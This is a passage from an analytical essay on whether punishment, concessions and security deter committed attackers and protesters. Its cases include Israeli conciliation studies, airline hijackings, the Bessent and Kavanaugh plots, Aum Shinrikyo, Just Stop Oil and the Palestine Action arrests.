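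In 2006 Hezbollah kidnapped Israeli soldiers at the border, and Israel responded with a month-long war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that his side had seen less than a 1% chance of a war on that scale, and would "definitely not have done it" had it known. Wilner partly blames Israel for failing to make clear that it would no longer tolerate such raids. If Nasrallah's estimate was sincere, a loss that Hezbollah valued at 500 years would have counted for less than five once multiplied by its probability. But he had an obvious reason to say he had not expected the war, because he was speaking to a country that had just suffered its devastation.

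### Counting Israel's threats and offers

A few cases cannot show whether offers usually reduce violence. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) tested this in *Moving Beyond Deterrence* by counting what Israel did to and for Palestinians between June 1987 and December 2004. A computer program searched 243,448 Reuters articles, and research assistants checked and corrected the results. The resulting dataset has 6,070 Israeli government actions, more than 90% of them towards Palestinians.

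The researchers placed each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. Conciliatory actions included withdrawing from a town, lifting a curfew, agreeing to talks and admitting a mistake. Repressive ones included threats, arrests, demolitions and shootings. An average month had about 18 repressive actions and fewer than eight conciliatory ones.

They then tested whether these actions predicted the number of Palestinian attacks in the following month, controlling for attacks in the previous four months. The analysis covered 191 months, and the full dataset contained 1,208 attacks. Repression was not significantly associated with fewer attacks in any period. The results for conciliation varied by period.

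| Period | More conciliatory actions | More repressive actions |
|---|---|---|
| First intifada, 1987–1993 | More attacks at first, then fewer | No clear effect |
| Oslo peace process, 1993–2000 | More attacks at first, then fewer | No clear effect |
| Second intifada, 2000–2004 | Fewer attacks | More attacks |

During the second intifada, each extra conciliatory action was associated with about 5% fewer attacks the next month, and each extra repressive action with about 2% more. Five more conciliatory actions in a month would be associated with about 24% fewer attacks, a drop from an average of almost eight to about six. This pattern held even though Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, religious groups that refused to recognise Israel, carried out most of the attacks in those years. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that such groups depend on ordinary Palestinians for recruits and support, and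 that offers to the wider population can reduce both.

They report that, across all three periods, attacks rose with conciliatory actions up to about eight a month and fell beyond that. The published estimates predict fewer attacks than in a month with no conciliatory actions only when there were more than 16. The average month in the first intifada and during the Oslo process was below the turning point for its period, so a typical small increase in conciliation went with more violence.

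Dugan and Chenoweth think Palestinians may have doubted Israel's sincerity when it made only a few gestures, or armed groups may have pressed for more. Who received the concessions also seemed to matter. In the first intifada, attacks tended to increase after Israel made a few concessions to militants, such as releasing prisoners, but not after concessions to Palestinians in general. This fits Trager and Zagorcheva's advice about prisoners.

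The study cannot show that the gestures caused attacks to fall, because Israel may have made more of them when it expected the violence to ease. In the study's data, a minister's optimistic remark also counts the same as a military withdrawal, and the clearest result comes from only 52 months.

News reports may also misrepresent what Israel did. Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, repeated part of the study with declassified Israeli security records from 1987 to 1992. They argue that governments publicise conciliation and hide repression, which skews what reporters see. With the security records, they found no evidence that conciliation had an effect. Their data end eight years before the second intifada, so they do not test the study's strongest result, but they leave little reason to think that conciliation reduced attacks in the earlier period.

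### Taking away the justification

A cause can lose legitimacy as well as territory or money. Wilner argues that armed groups value prestige, social cohesion and religious legitimacy, and that governments should look for ways to threaten these without using force. Delegitimisation means weakening the moral or religious justification for an attack.

This could change several parts of an attacker's decision. If a recruit comes to believe that killing civilians is a sin, the attack is worth less to him, so B falls. If a cleric he trusts persuades him that God will punish the attack instead of rewarding it, S could turn from negative to positive. If his neighbours would be ashamed of the attack instead of proud of it, he would lose less standing by backing out.

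Two historical cases offer some support. Dugan and Chenoweth cite the Armenian militant group ASALA, whose attacks fell quickly after it lost the support of Armenians abroad. They also report that after a popular backlash against the killing of 11 Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, Palestinian groups concentrated on attacks inside Israel. But in both cases the groups had damaged their own reputations, so neither shows that a government could deliberately produce the same effect.

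A government is often the wrong messenger. Committed actors have good reason to distrust an enemy's account of their religion, and a cleric who seems to speak for the state may lose his authority. More encouragingly, radicals in Hamid and colleagues' second experiment became less willing to fight and die when they thought their own community disapproved.

Delegitimisation only sometimes counts as deterrence. Trager and Zagorcheva treat persuasion as a separate strategy because it imposes no penalty. Delegitimisation comes closer to deterrence when people the group needs warn that they will disown it if it attacks civilians, because the group can then keep their support by holding back.

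### Rewarding violence and dividing the movement

Critics of concessions worry that other groups will take up arms to get the same treatment. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge this risk and say that a state must make clear why it treats groups differently. Philippine history suggests that this is difficult. An older Muslim rebel movement made peace in 1996 in return for promised greater autonomy. The MILF, which had split from it, kept fighting and later obtained a stronger autonomous region. Other groups could reasonably conclude that holding out wins better terms, although the government may have offered more in 2014 simply because the earlier arrangement had failed.

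The risk of appearing to reward violence also makes offers harder to believe. *Carrots, Not Sticks* (Chenoweth and Dugan, 2012) suggests that Israeli leaders may avoid conciliation because they consider it politically dangerous. A group that knows this will doubt that the next government will honour a concession.

Threats have their own credibility problem, because punishing a cause can do harm that the state wants to avoid. If Manila abolished the Muslim region's autonomy after an attack, it would punish millions of people and might restart the war. A state that faces several groups may also lack the resources to retaliate against all of them. Trager and Zagorcheva propose that such a state threaten to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, which would give each group a reason to be less violent than the others. This works only if groups can guess how the state ranks them,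 and it would not restrain a group that wanted to be known as the most dangerous.

A bargain can also split the group that accepts it. Members who value what the state offers will stay, while those who want something the state will never grant have a reason to leave. International Crisis Group (2019) described continuing violence by Islamic State supporters who remained outside the Philippine peace process. In 2017, militants linked to Islamic State seized the city of Marawi, and the five-month battle that followed killed more than 1,100 people.

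People who reject a bargain are likely to be the hardest to influence with another threat to the cause, because they have already turned down what the state could threaten to take away. But they may be easier to find. When the MILF began to cooperate with the Philippine army, it provided intelligence that included information on its own former members.

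## Does the risk of failure deter people whom punishment does not?

A state can still try to convince some committed actors that they will fail, even when it has nothing left to threaten them with and they have refused whatever it could offer. Someone who gives up fifty years of life to prison may think the sacrifice fair if it brings victory. If it achieves nothing, they have wasted the only life they could have given to the cause, and that waste hurts more the more they care about it.

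For the actor who values success at 1,000 years of life, punishment cannot raise the success threshold above 5%. A defender faces no comparable limit in reducing q, the actor's own estimate of the chance of success. If q falls below 5%, even this actor is deterred.

Denial can also have an effect above the threshold, because a life sentence leaves room for only one attempt. Suppose that success is worth 1,000 years to the actor, that an attempt has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 30% chance next year, and that either attempt leads to a life sentence, counted as a loss of 50 years. Acting today is then worth 50 years (100 minus 50), and waiting is worth 250 (300 minus 50). The punishment is the same either way, so the actor should choose the better chance. Guards who reduce today's chance from 30% to 10% therefore give the actor a reason to postpone an attempt that is still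 worth making. During the delay, the police may discover the plan or the actor may have second thoughts.

This argument fails for a martyr who wants to die whatever the attack achieves. It is also weak for people who think time is running out, since they don't expect a better opportunity later.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

Airline hijacking is a useful test because governments introduced new laws and security on known dates. Hijackers seized or tried to seize 39 flights from American airports in 1969 and two in 1973. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected data on 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide and analysed 826 of them, from the period up to 1985. They classified 123 as terrorist because the hijackers used fear or force for a political, religious or other social goal. In most of the rest, the hijackers wanted a ransom,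 a flight to Cuba or an escape from their own country.

Their account of the hijacker's choice uses the version of the condition in which hijackers are punished only if they fail. This suits hijacking because hijackers who reached a friendly country could often avoid prosecution. They used the same kind of hazard model as the study of Northern Ireland to estimate how the risk of a new attempt changed after each measure. The percentages below are calculated from their published coefficients.

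| Measure | Terrorist hijackings | Other hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba makes hijacking a crime, October 1970 | 119% higher | 13% lower |
| US orders tighter screening, January 1972 | 64% lower | 2% lower |
| Metal detectors, police at checkpoints and a US–Cuban agreement on hijackers, early 1973 | 47% lower | 63% lower |

Only the 63% fall was statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones, though they acknowledge that the evidence for a difference is weak. The gap between 47% and 63% could easily be due to chance. With only 123 terrorist cases, the effect of the 1973 measures on terrorists could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a sixth. The 1972 order seems to have affected terrorists more than other hijackers, although that difference could also be due to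 chance.

Terrorists also had less contact with the new security. American airports installed metal detectors first and other countries followed gradually, but only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States. After the 1973 measures, the estimated chance of success for all hijackings of flights from American airports fell from 30% to 5%, and the risk of a new attempt fell by 80%. Dugan and colleagues found no clear change in terrorists' success. Terrorists' chance of success may not have fallen much, so the study does not show that they ignored a lower chance.

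The definition of success is also a problem, because it does not match what some hijackers want. The Federal Aviation Administration, which supplied most of the data, counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and avoided immediate arrest or death. The attacks of September 2001 failed by this definition. In January 1980 three men seized an Air France airliner over Beirut to draw attention to the disappearance of a Shi'ite leader in Libya. Hijackers like these can be arrested on the runway and still get the publicity they wanted. To deter them, a government would have to make publicity unlikely, which metal detectors do only if they keep the hijackers off the aircraft.

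### Penalties, examples and people stopped at the gate

It is less clear whether harsher penalties also helped. Dugan and colleagues treat Cuba's law as an increase in the severity of punishment, and the risk of another hijacking to Cuba fell by about 34% after it. But before the law, a hijacker who reached Havana could expect to stay there, and afterwards he might be arrested on landing. The estimated success rate of these hijackings fell from 86% to 50%. The law therefore worked at least partly as denial for hijackers who wanted to live in Cuba.

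Earlier studies disagree about whether longer prison sentences deter hijackers. Dugan and colleagues report that William Landes found fewer hijackings in the United States when arrest was more likely and when sentences were longer. Robert Chauncey compared five measures and found that hijackings fell only after two that made capture more certain. Neither study separated political hijackers from others.

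How hijackers reacted to one another is better evidence that they cared about their chances. Robert Holden's study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972, which Dugan and colleagues summarise, found that each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 more attempts, and each successful hijacking for ransom led to two more. Failed hijackings led to none. Dugan and colleagues also found that attempts became more frequent after a cluster of successes, but not among terrorists. Terrorists may not have cared about their chances of success, or may have judged an earlier hijacking by how much attention it attracted.

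Some of the fall in hijacking attempts came from stopping people at the security gate rather than deterring them. The aviation authority recorded a hijacking only if the hijacker got past the gate, so its figures left out both people caught there with a weapon and people who stayed at home. Minor (1975), in *Skyjacking Crime Control Models*, concluded that the programmes before 1973 had no major deterrent effect and that the screening of 1973 and 1974 worked by prevention. Landes estimated that without compulsory screening there would have been 41 to 67 more American hijackings between 1973 and 1976, when there were 11. That is a large benefit, but the estimate doesn't separate people who were deterred from people who were stopped.

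### How attackers judge security

Deterrence by denial works only if attackers notice security and take it seriously. Gill, Marchment and colleagues (2020) argue in *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk, Attack Planning, and Attack* that terrorists across many ideologies and kinds of organisation weigh security and risk continually and rationally. They studied the decisions that go into a particular attack, whereas most earlier research was about why an organisation turns to violence.

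The research drew on more than 80 terrorist autobiographies, according to a summary by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Some attacks were nearly spontaneous, while others followed long preparation. According to a related CREST guide, the amount of planning can depend on how complicated the attack is, whether an opportunity suddenly appears and what the attackers think the police are doing. Some attackers therefore have little time to notice new security, and a measure announced months in advance may never influence someone who decides within hours.

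Autobiographies have weaknesses as evidence. Their authors survived, usually after a career in violence, and many would rather appear careful than reckless. People who gave up before their first attack because of security have no such career to write about. The books can show that experienced attackers thought about guards and escape routes, but not how often this made someone give up.

An attacker may avoid a police patrol because he doesn't want to go to prison, or because arrest would prevent the attack. He would behave the same way in either case, so his caution doesn't show that he fears punishment. Someone who had already accepted prison would have only the second motive.

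### Two people who turned back

On 18 August 2026 a federal judge sentenced Riley English to six years and one month in prison for a plot to kill US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. English, whom the court documents call Ryan, had driven from Massachusetts to Washington in January 2025 with a knife and two small firebombs made from vodka bottles. At the Capitol, she walked up to a police officer and asked to turn herself in.

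IBTimes UK's *'I Was Going To Kill Scott Bessent'* (2026) reported that she gave up because of heavy security and the possible harm to bystanders. Official accounts support only part of this. According to court records described in NBC Washington's *Armed man at Capitol threatened to kill Scott Bessent, Pete Hegseth*, she looked at the Capitol's security and thought she would have to kill at least three officers to reach Bessent. The Justice Department's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Charges Related to the Attempt to Assassinate* describes the surrender without giving a reason for it. McColgan, in *Massachusetts man wanted to assassinate Trump Cabinet member with Molotov cocktails*, calls the surrender an apparent change of heart.

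Fear of punishment is not an obvious explanation. English had accepted that the police might kill her, according to an affidavit quoted by the Daily Hampshire Gazette. She also told officers she was terminally ill and "wanted to do something before I go" (Kunzelman, 2026, *A woman inspired by Luigi Mangione to try bombing Scott Bessent*). A person in this position has few years to lose and no reason to wait for a better opportunity, so the guards could have influenced her mainly by making failure likely.

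But the guards also made the attack harder for English to justify morally. She had come to kill a man she considered part of a hateful government, and now she would have to kill three police officers first. Someone who isn't afraid of a guard may still be unwilling to hurt one. That unwillingness depends on the attacker's conscience, and the condition leaves it out. It covers only what the attacker personally loses and what the cause gains or loses.

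It is also doubtful whether English was calculating at all. Her lawyer described the plot as "a cry for help", and the judge saw no sign that she acted rationally that day. The judge put the plot's chance of success at "exceedingly low or non-existent", since Bessent was not at the Capitol and the firebombs apparently could not ignite. These obstacles protected Bessent but did not stop English from driving to Washington, and they could have deterred her only if she had known about them.

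The case of Sophie Roske is better documented. She travelled from California in June 2022 to kill the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh, hoping to change the court's votes "for decades to come", according to the Justice Department's *Government's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2025). Three months earlier she had written online that she was too unwell to fear death but that "prison sounds worse". The prospect of punishment led her to search for countries that were unlikely to extradite her, but it did not stop her from buying a pistol and crossing the country.

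Roske's taxi stopped outside Kavanaugh's house at about one in the morning. Two deputy US marshals were there in separate cars, and one of them opened her door slightly, which lit up the inside of the car. Roske later told police she noticed them at once and realised they were "keeping a lookout". She walked past the house, talked to her sister on the phone for about 20 minutes and then called the emergency services.

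Prosecutors argued that the would-be Kavanaugh assassin would have gone ahead "if the coast was clear", the ABA Journal reported. Her lawyers said that she had "a crisis of conscience", according to Bloomberg Government's *Would-Be Kavanaugh Assassin Gets Just Over 8 Years in Prison*. The judge gave her credit for abandoning a plot that the police knew nothing about, The Baltimore Banner reported, and sentenced her to just over eight years instead of the 30 or more that prosecutors wanted.

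Both explanations may be partly right. The marshals best explain why Roske walked past the house, but they don't explain why she then phoned to report herself and faced the prison sentence she had dreaded. She had marked the homes of four justices on a map and could have tried another address. The marshals may have mattered most because they interrupted her and left time for the conversation with her sister. They could do this only because she saw them, whereas hidden guards would have had to catch her.

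### Moving to an easier target

When a target becomes harder to attack, an attacker looking for better odds can move to a different place as easily as wait for a later date, and some do move. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but kidnappings and assassinations rose. Anyone counting only hijackings would have concluded that the detectors deterred attackers, although some of the same people may have changed their methods.

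Someone who switches to another target or method has been deterred from one act but not from violence. The switch can still save lives if the new target is less valuable to the attacker or the new method kills fewer people. How easy it is to switch depends on the attacker's aim. A group that wants publicity can get it by attacking almost any city. Roske wanted to change the majority on one court, so only a few people were targets that could have served her purpose, and a government can guard a few people well.

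### Deterring the people an attacker needs

A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by using guards and locks against the attacker, and also by discouraging the people who help. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats a terrorist group as a system whose members want and fear different things. A leader, a bomber, a supplier and a rich donor may all support the same attack without being equally willing to suffer for it.

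Davis and Jenkins doubt that offers would influence someone with the "unshakable commitment of an Osama bin Laden". They expect more from pressure on states that support terrorists and on "wealthy financiers living the good life", as a summary of *Deterrence & influence in counterterrorism* puts it. Such a donor can lose a house, a business and a reputation without taking part in an attack. Davis and Jenkins also recommend a credible threat of force against any state or group that helps terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. Wilner adds that armed groups have to recruit, train, arm and pay their followers, and that outsiders supply much of their diplomatic and popular support.

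Helpers are easier to deter even when they care as much as the attacker does. A donor doesn't decide whether the plan exists, only how much to improve its chances. If Δq is the increase in the chance of success that the donation brings about, the donor gives when

**Δq × B > p × S**

Suppose a donor values success at 1,000 years of life, like the committed actor in the earlier examples, and a donation would raise the chance of success by half a percentage point. The donation is worth five years to the donor. A one-in-three chance of a 20-year sentence means an average of 6.7 years in prison, which is enough to deter the donor. The same threat would hardly affect an attacker with a 30% chance of success, for whom the attempt is worth 300 years. If the donor is only a tenth as committed, the donation is worth six months, and a much milder penalty would deter them.

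However, Δq is small when someone else could easily provide the same help, so the helpers who are easiest to deter are often those whose absence matters least. Deterring one donor among fifty achieves little unless the same threat also deters most of the others. Deterring the only chemist who can make the weapon would achieve much more, but a committed chemist knows how much their help matters and will be harder to deter.

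Even a modest threat can have a large effect on a plan that needs several people who would be hard to replace. Suppose a plan needs five such people, and each independently has a 20% chance of pulling out. The chance that all five stay is 33%. If a threat raises each person's chance of pulling out to 30%, the chance that all five stay falls to 17%, so about half as many plans go ahead. For someone who works alone, the same threat reduces the chance of going ahead only from 80% to 70%. A larger group also includes more people who could inform the police.

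Threatening to punish helpers should work best early, as it does with recruits. Someone who has only lent a car or passed on some money may not yet have committed a serious crime. Later, the helper may already expect fifteen years in prison, so the threat of a slightly longer sentence will have little effect. Leniency for people who leave can restore the difference in punishment between stopping and continuing.

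### Were any financiers or suppliers deterred?

Direct evidence is scarce. Davis and Jenkins proposed a strategy in the first year of the war on al-Qaeda, too early to report its results. Their later article, *A System Approach to Deterring and Influencing Terrorists* (2004), describes classic deterrence as only one of many ways to influence the members of a terrorist system. A donor who appears to stop giving may have been afraid, lost interest or found a less visible way to send money. Freezing a bank account prevents payments whether or not its owner is afraid, so frozen accounts don't show whether donors were deterred.

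The closest cases are the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which promised to help arrest foreign jihadists when its own aims were at risk, and the Palestinian recruits' relatives who went to the army to save their houses. Cuba also stopped welcoming hijackers, but the hijacking study gives no evidence that it did so out of fear.

Helpers can also be as committed as the people they help. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States demanded that the Taliban, who then governed most of Afghanistan, hand over bin Laden. They refused, and within three months they had lost power. Threats to helpers work when helping is a minor concern for them, as it was for the Moro front, but it evidently mattered more to the Taliban.

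A supplier with many customers should be among the easiest to influence, since losing one sale costs little compared with losing the whole business. Companies that sell computing power would be in this position if a forbidden AI project wanted to buy from them.

### Attackers who need nobody

A state cannot deter people from helping a lone attacker when they know nothing about the plot. Roske bought a pistol from a gun shop, a ticket from an airline and a ride from a taxi driver, and English needed only vodka and a sweatshirt to make her firebombs. None of the sellers had any reason to think they were helping to kill someone. The state can still make gun shops check their customers.

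Working alone has disadvantages for the attacker too. Nobody with experience told English that her firebombs would not burn. A lone attacker also has no commander to disappoint, so W, the loss from backing out, is usually lower. Roske and English both gave up within yards of where they meant to attack, and neither had comrades to face afterwards. An isolated attacker is harder to influence through other people but may be freer to stop.

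People who are not helping with a plot can still notice signs of it. Roske told another user of an online chat service that she wanted to "remove some people from the supreme court" and was "shooting for 3". Law enforcement learned of the plot only when she called. If a friend or stranger had reported such a message, the police could have found her before she bought the ticket, but that would have been prevention rather than deterrence.

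### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had far greater resources than any lone attacker and depended very little on outsiders. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Followers had handed over their savings, and the group ran its own businesses, including computer shops, so it had no outside donors to deter. Its own scientists did the research, and it built a sarin factory at its compound near Mount Fuji. It had to buy chemicals, but did so through companies it controlled.

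Failure didn't discourage Aum Shinrikyo. In the early 1990s the group tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. It then put more effort into chemical weapons, and in June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The group had lost some money and time in the earlier failures, but nobody had gone to prison and its laboratories were still running. The risk of a wasted sacrifice may not deter an organisation that can replace what it loses in a failed attempt and try again.

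The case does not prove that threats would have been useless, because Aum had faced few. It was a legally recognised religion, and the police were slow to investigate it. Its leaders do seem to have feared discovery. After a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that traces linked to sarin had been found near the compound, the group destroyed most of its stock.

In March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo's leaders learned that the police were about to raid them. They had a new batch of sarin made in a hurry and ordered the Tokyo subway attack to distract the police. Until then they could wait for a better weapon, but a raid would have ended their chance to attack. The threat of being stopped therefore made an immediate attack more attractive, even with impure sarin that probably killed fewer people than a better batch would have. Police entered the compound two days after the attack. A surprise search in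 January would have left the group no time to make more sarin.

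## How have protesters and scientists who broke rules from conviction responded to punishment?

Most people who accept punishment for a cause do not want to hurt anyone. People who commit civil disobedience can use an arrest to win support, so the effect of a harsher penalty on them is hard to predict.

### Why accept the penalty?

In April 1963 the police in Birmingham, Alabama, jailed Martin Luther King for leading a march that a court had forbidden. King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* answered local clergymen who had criticised the protests. King wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and "with a willingness to accept the penalty". He argued that someone who goes to prison to arouse the conscience of the community is expressing "the highest respect for law".

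The philosopher John Rawls developed the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that civil disobedience must be public, non-violent and conscientious, and that it appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Protesters who act openly and accept the legal consequences show "fidelity to law", meaning that they reject one law or policy but still accept the legal system as a whole. Rawls was describing a nearly just society, where most citizens share a sense of justice. Where most citizens don't share one, going to prison may not persuade anyone.

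Rawls also thought of openness and non-violence as a bond that protesters post to prove their sincerity. Suppose an attention-seeker would give up a week of liberty for an evening on the news, while a sincere protester would give up a year for the cause. Both would accept a small fine, so the public could not tell them apart, but only the sincere protester would accept a month in prison.

A harsher penalty reduces the number of people who take part but can make each of them more persuasive. If 1,000 supporters would risk a night in a cell and only 50 would risk three years in prison, the longer sentence weakens the campaign unless each long-term prisoner wins over at least 20 times as many people as someone held overnight.

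King's campaign in Albany, Georgia, shows how cutting a punishment short can frustrate such protesters. In July 1962 a court there let King choose between a $178 fine and 45 days in jail. King chose jail, but within days the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, released him, saying that an unidentified man had paid the fine. Pritchett had also told his officers to avoid violence in public, and King left the city having achieved little. In Birmingham the following year, the police turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children, in front of cameras. Both cities jailed hundreds of people, so the different results suggest that the sight of police attacking people who did not fight back did more to change opinion than the jail terms.

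Protesters can accept a penalty without agreeing that they deserve it. King appealed against his conviction over the Birmingham march, lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four in 1967, and then served the sentence. The historian Howard Zinn went further in *Disobedience and Democracy* (1968), arguing that if a law is unjust, the punishment for breaking it is unjust too, and the protester has no duty to submit. Protesters who take Zinn's advice will try to escape punishment, so a higher chance of arrest gives them a reason not to break the law, as it does a burglar.

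British judges have treated acceptance of the penalty as one side of a bargain. In a 2006 case about protesters who had tried to obstruct the invasion of Iraq, some by breaking into an air base, Lord Hoffmann said that, by convention, protesters do no excessive damage and show their sincerity by accepting the penalty. In return, he said, police and prosecutors show restraint, and magistrates take conscientious motives into account when sentencing. The British state has been less restrained in recent years.

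### Long sentences for Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil formed in 2022 to demand an end to new British oil and gas projects. Its supporters blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting. Forty-five of them climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, over four days in November 2022. Prosecutors said the protest delayed more than 700,000 drivers and cost the economy at least £765,000.

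On 18 July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, to five years in prison and four other activists to four years each for conspiring to cause a public nuisance. They had joined an online call to recruit people for the M25 protest. Campaigners called these the longest sentences ever passed in Britain for non-violent protest. A three-year sentence given in 2023 to a man who climbed a bridge over the Thames had already seemed exceptional.

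The Court of Appeal reduced the sentences in March 2025. Hallam's fell to four years, two of the others to three years, and the remaining two to 30 months. The court also took two months off a sentence in a separate case, but it rejected the other ten activists' appeals. Sentences for this kind of protest remained much longer than a few years earlier.

The most committed supporters kept protesting after the long sentences began. On 27 September 2024 a judge jailed Phoebe Plummer for two years and Anna Holland for 20 months for the soup attack. Within hours, three more people threw soup at two Van Gogh paintings in the same gallery. In January 2025 activists painted a climate slogan on Charles Darwin's grave.

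On 27 March 2025, less than three weeks after the appeal ruling, Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its campaign. It held a final march on 26 April. The group said it had won because ending new oil and gas licences was now government policy. That doesn't explain the timing, because Labour had promised this in 2023 and the group had carried on after Labour took office in July 2024, with a new demand for a treaty to end fossil fuel use by 2030.

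The prison sentences may have made recruitment harder. Hundreds of people risked arrest in the autumn of 2022, while the group's best-known protests in its last winter involved only two or three people each. If supporters stayed away because they feared prison, the sentences deterred the movement's less committed members even though they did not deter its core.

Other things also changed during those years, however. New laws gave the police more power to break up slow marches and arrest people who locked themselves to objects. Companies and public bodies obtained injunctions, which exposed protesters to large legal bills. Prison also took experienced organisers out of the campaign, which is prevention rather than deterrence, and some volunteers must have been tired. The end of the campaign is consistent with deterrence, but there is no way to tell how much the sentences contributed.

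It is just as hard to tell whether the prisoners persuaded anyone. Polls found that most Britons disliked Just Stop Oil. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed people before and after the M25 protests and found that greater awareness of the group went with more support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. The long sentences came more than a year later, so this finding concerns the disruption rather than the punishment.

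### Thousands of deliberate arrests

Palestine Action tried to shut down the British business of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer, by damaging its property and that of linked companies. On 20 June 2025, three activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and damaged two military planes with spray paint. The government's ban on the group as a terrorist organisation took effect on 5 July, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026).

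Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) reported that membership of Palestine Action and support for it became crimes punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Displaying a sign in support is a lesser offence, punishable by up to six months. Protesters began to gather in public with placards that read "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action", knowing that the police would arrest them.

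The police made 63 terrorism arrests between April and June 2025, and 1,706 in the next three months, according to Arab News' *Terrorism arrests in UK surged by 660% after Palestine Action ban*. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) counts 3,867 in the year to June 2026, up from 234 the year before. Novara Media's *UK Terrorism Arrests up 1,553% Since Palestine Action Ban* (2026) reported that 3,630 of these were linked to support for Palestine Action. The remaining 237 arrests nearly equal the previous year's total.

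Tobin (2026) reported in *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* that there had been more than 4,000 arrests over support for the group by November 2026. The arrests did not end the defiance. They do not show that people became more willing to break the law, however, because holding up the sign was legal before July 2025, and the ban created the offence as well as the penalty. The case therefore differs from the backlash that can follow the repression of a violent campaign.

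### Who turned up, and who stayed at home

People arrested over Palestine Action had an average age of 57, compared with 30 for other terrorism suspects, Arab News reported. They included a priest, a former financial adviser and a military veteran. *Palestine Action's many 'nans' put themselves on the line* (Shehadi, 2026) described older campaigners deliberately inflating the number of terrorism arrests. One protester, now 84, went back a year after the ban and was arrested again, according to Novara Media's *Britain’s Year of Arresting Pensioners As Terrorists Has Taken a Hatchet* (2026).

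Age probably affects S, the severity of the punishment. A terrorism conviction can end a young teacher's career, but a retired teacher has no job to lose. If younger supporters of the protest stayed away for this reason, the threat deterred them, though a count of arrests wouldn't show it.

Arrests slowed over time. Police made about 540 Palestine Action arrests a month from July to September 2025 and about 220 a month over the next nine months. Tobin's total and the organisers' count of about 4,200 imply 100 to 140 a month between July and early November 2026.

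Fear could explain part of this decline, but so could police behaviour. In February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban was unlawful. London's Metropolitan Police then said it would gather evidence instead of arresting supporters, although campaigners complained of two arrests the following month, Middle East Eye (2026) reported. The force resumed arrests while the government appealed, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026). Organisers also choose when to hold mass protests, and the police arrested more than 300 people on one Saturday at the end of October 2026.

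Protesters who refuse to be frightened by prosecution can still suffer from it. Marji Mansfield, a 69-year-old defendant who had not yet been tried, described sleepless nights, expensive journeys and strain on her family in The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026). For many of these protesters, the legal process is likely to be a heavier burden than the sentence.

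### Safety in numbers

A mass protest can also reduce p, each person's chance of punishment. Suppose the courts can try 1,000 cases a year. If 1,000 people break the law, each of them can expect a trial. If 4,000 do, the chance falls to one in four, so each extra protester slightly lowers the risk for the others. Such a campaign can grow even if nobody in it would take part knowing they would go to prison.

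The organisers, Defend Our Juries, made a similar argument to Novara Media, saying that mass opposition makes unjust laws unenforceable. Prosecutors moved quickly at first. They charged at least 138 people with displaying support for the banned group in about two months, compared with 34 charged with the same offence over any banned group between 2001 and June 2025, according to The Independent (2025). But by June 2026, only 634 of the 3,630 arrests, or about one in six, had led to a charge.

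That proportion was soon out of date. More than 2,000 cases were due before a London court on 30 July 2026, but by then officials had postponed them until late October because of the legal challenge to the ban. The large number of cases had delayed punishment but had not clearly prevented it.

In June the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's decision and upheld the ban. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court heard a further appeal on 4 and 5 November and reserved its judgment. The lawyer for Palestine Action's co-founder, Huda Ammori, argued that the group's aims are compatible with liberal democratic values. The government's lawyer replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life. The ban remained in force during the appeal.

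The High Court's ruling had raised the prospect that hundreds of prosecutions would collapse, and a ruling for Ammori could raise it again. Some protesters may therefore expect never to serve a sentence, which makes their willingness to be arrested weaker evidence than King's that people will accept prison when it is certain.

The arrests have drawn some sympathy from within the government. When an interviewer asked the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, about the elderly defendants, he replied, "I don't think anyone's intent was to have those people criminalised." But the government still defends the ban.

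### Placards and sledgehammers

The ban was aimed mainly at Palestine Action itself, not at the people with placards. According to the Court of Appeal, the group organised in secret cells, and its "Underground Manual" advised members on smashing property and avoiding detection. The court concluded that it was not a civil disobedience group. The judges contrasted it with the suffragettes, who they said campaigned openly for votes for women (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)*, 2026).

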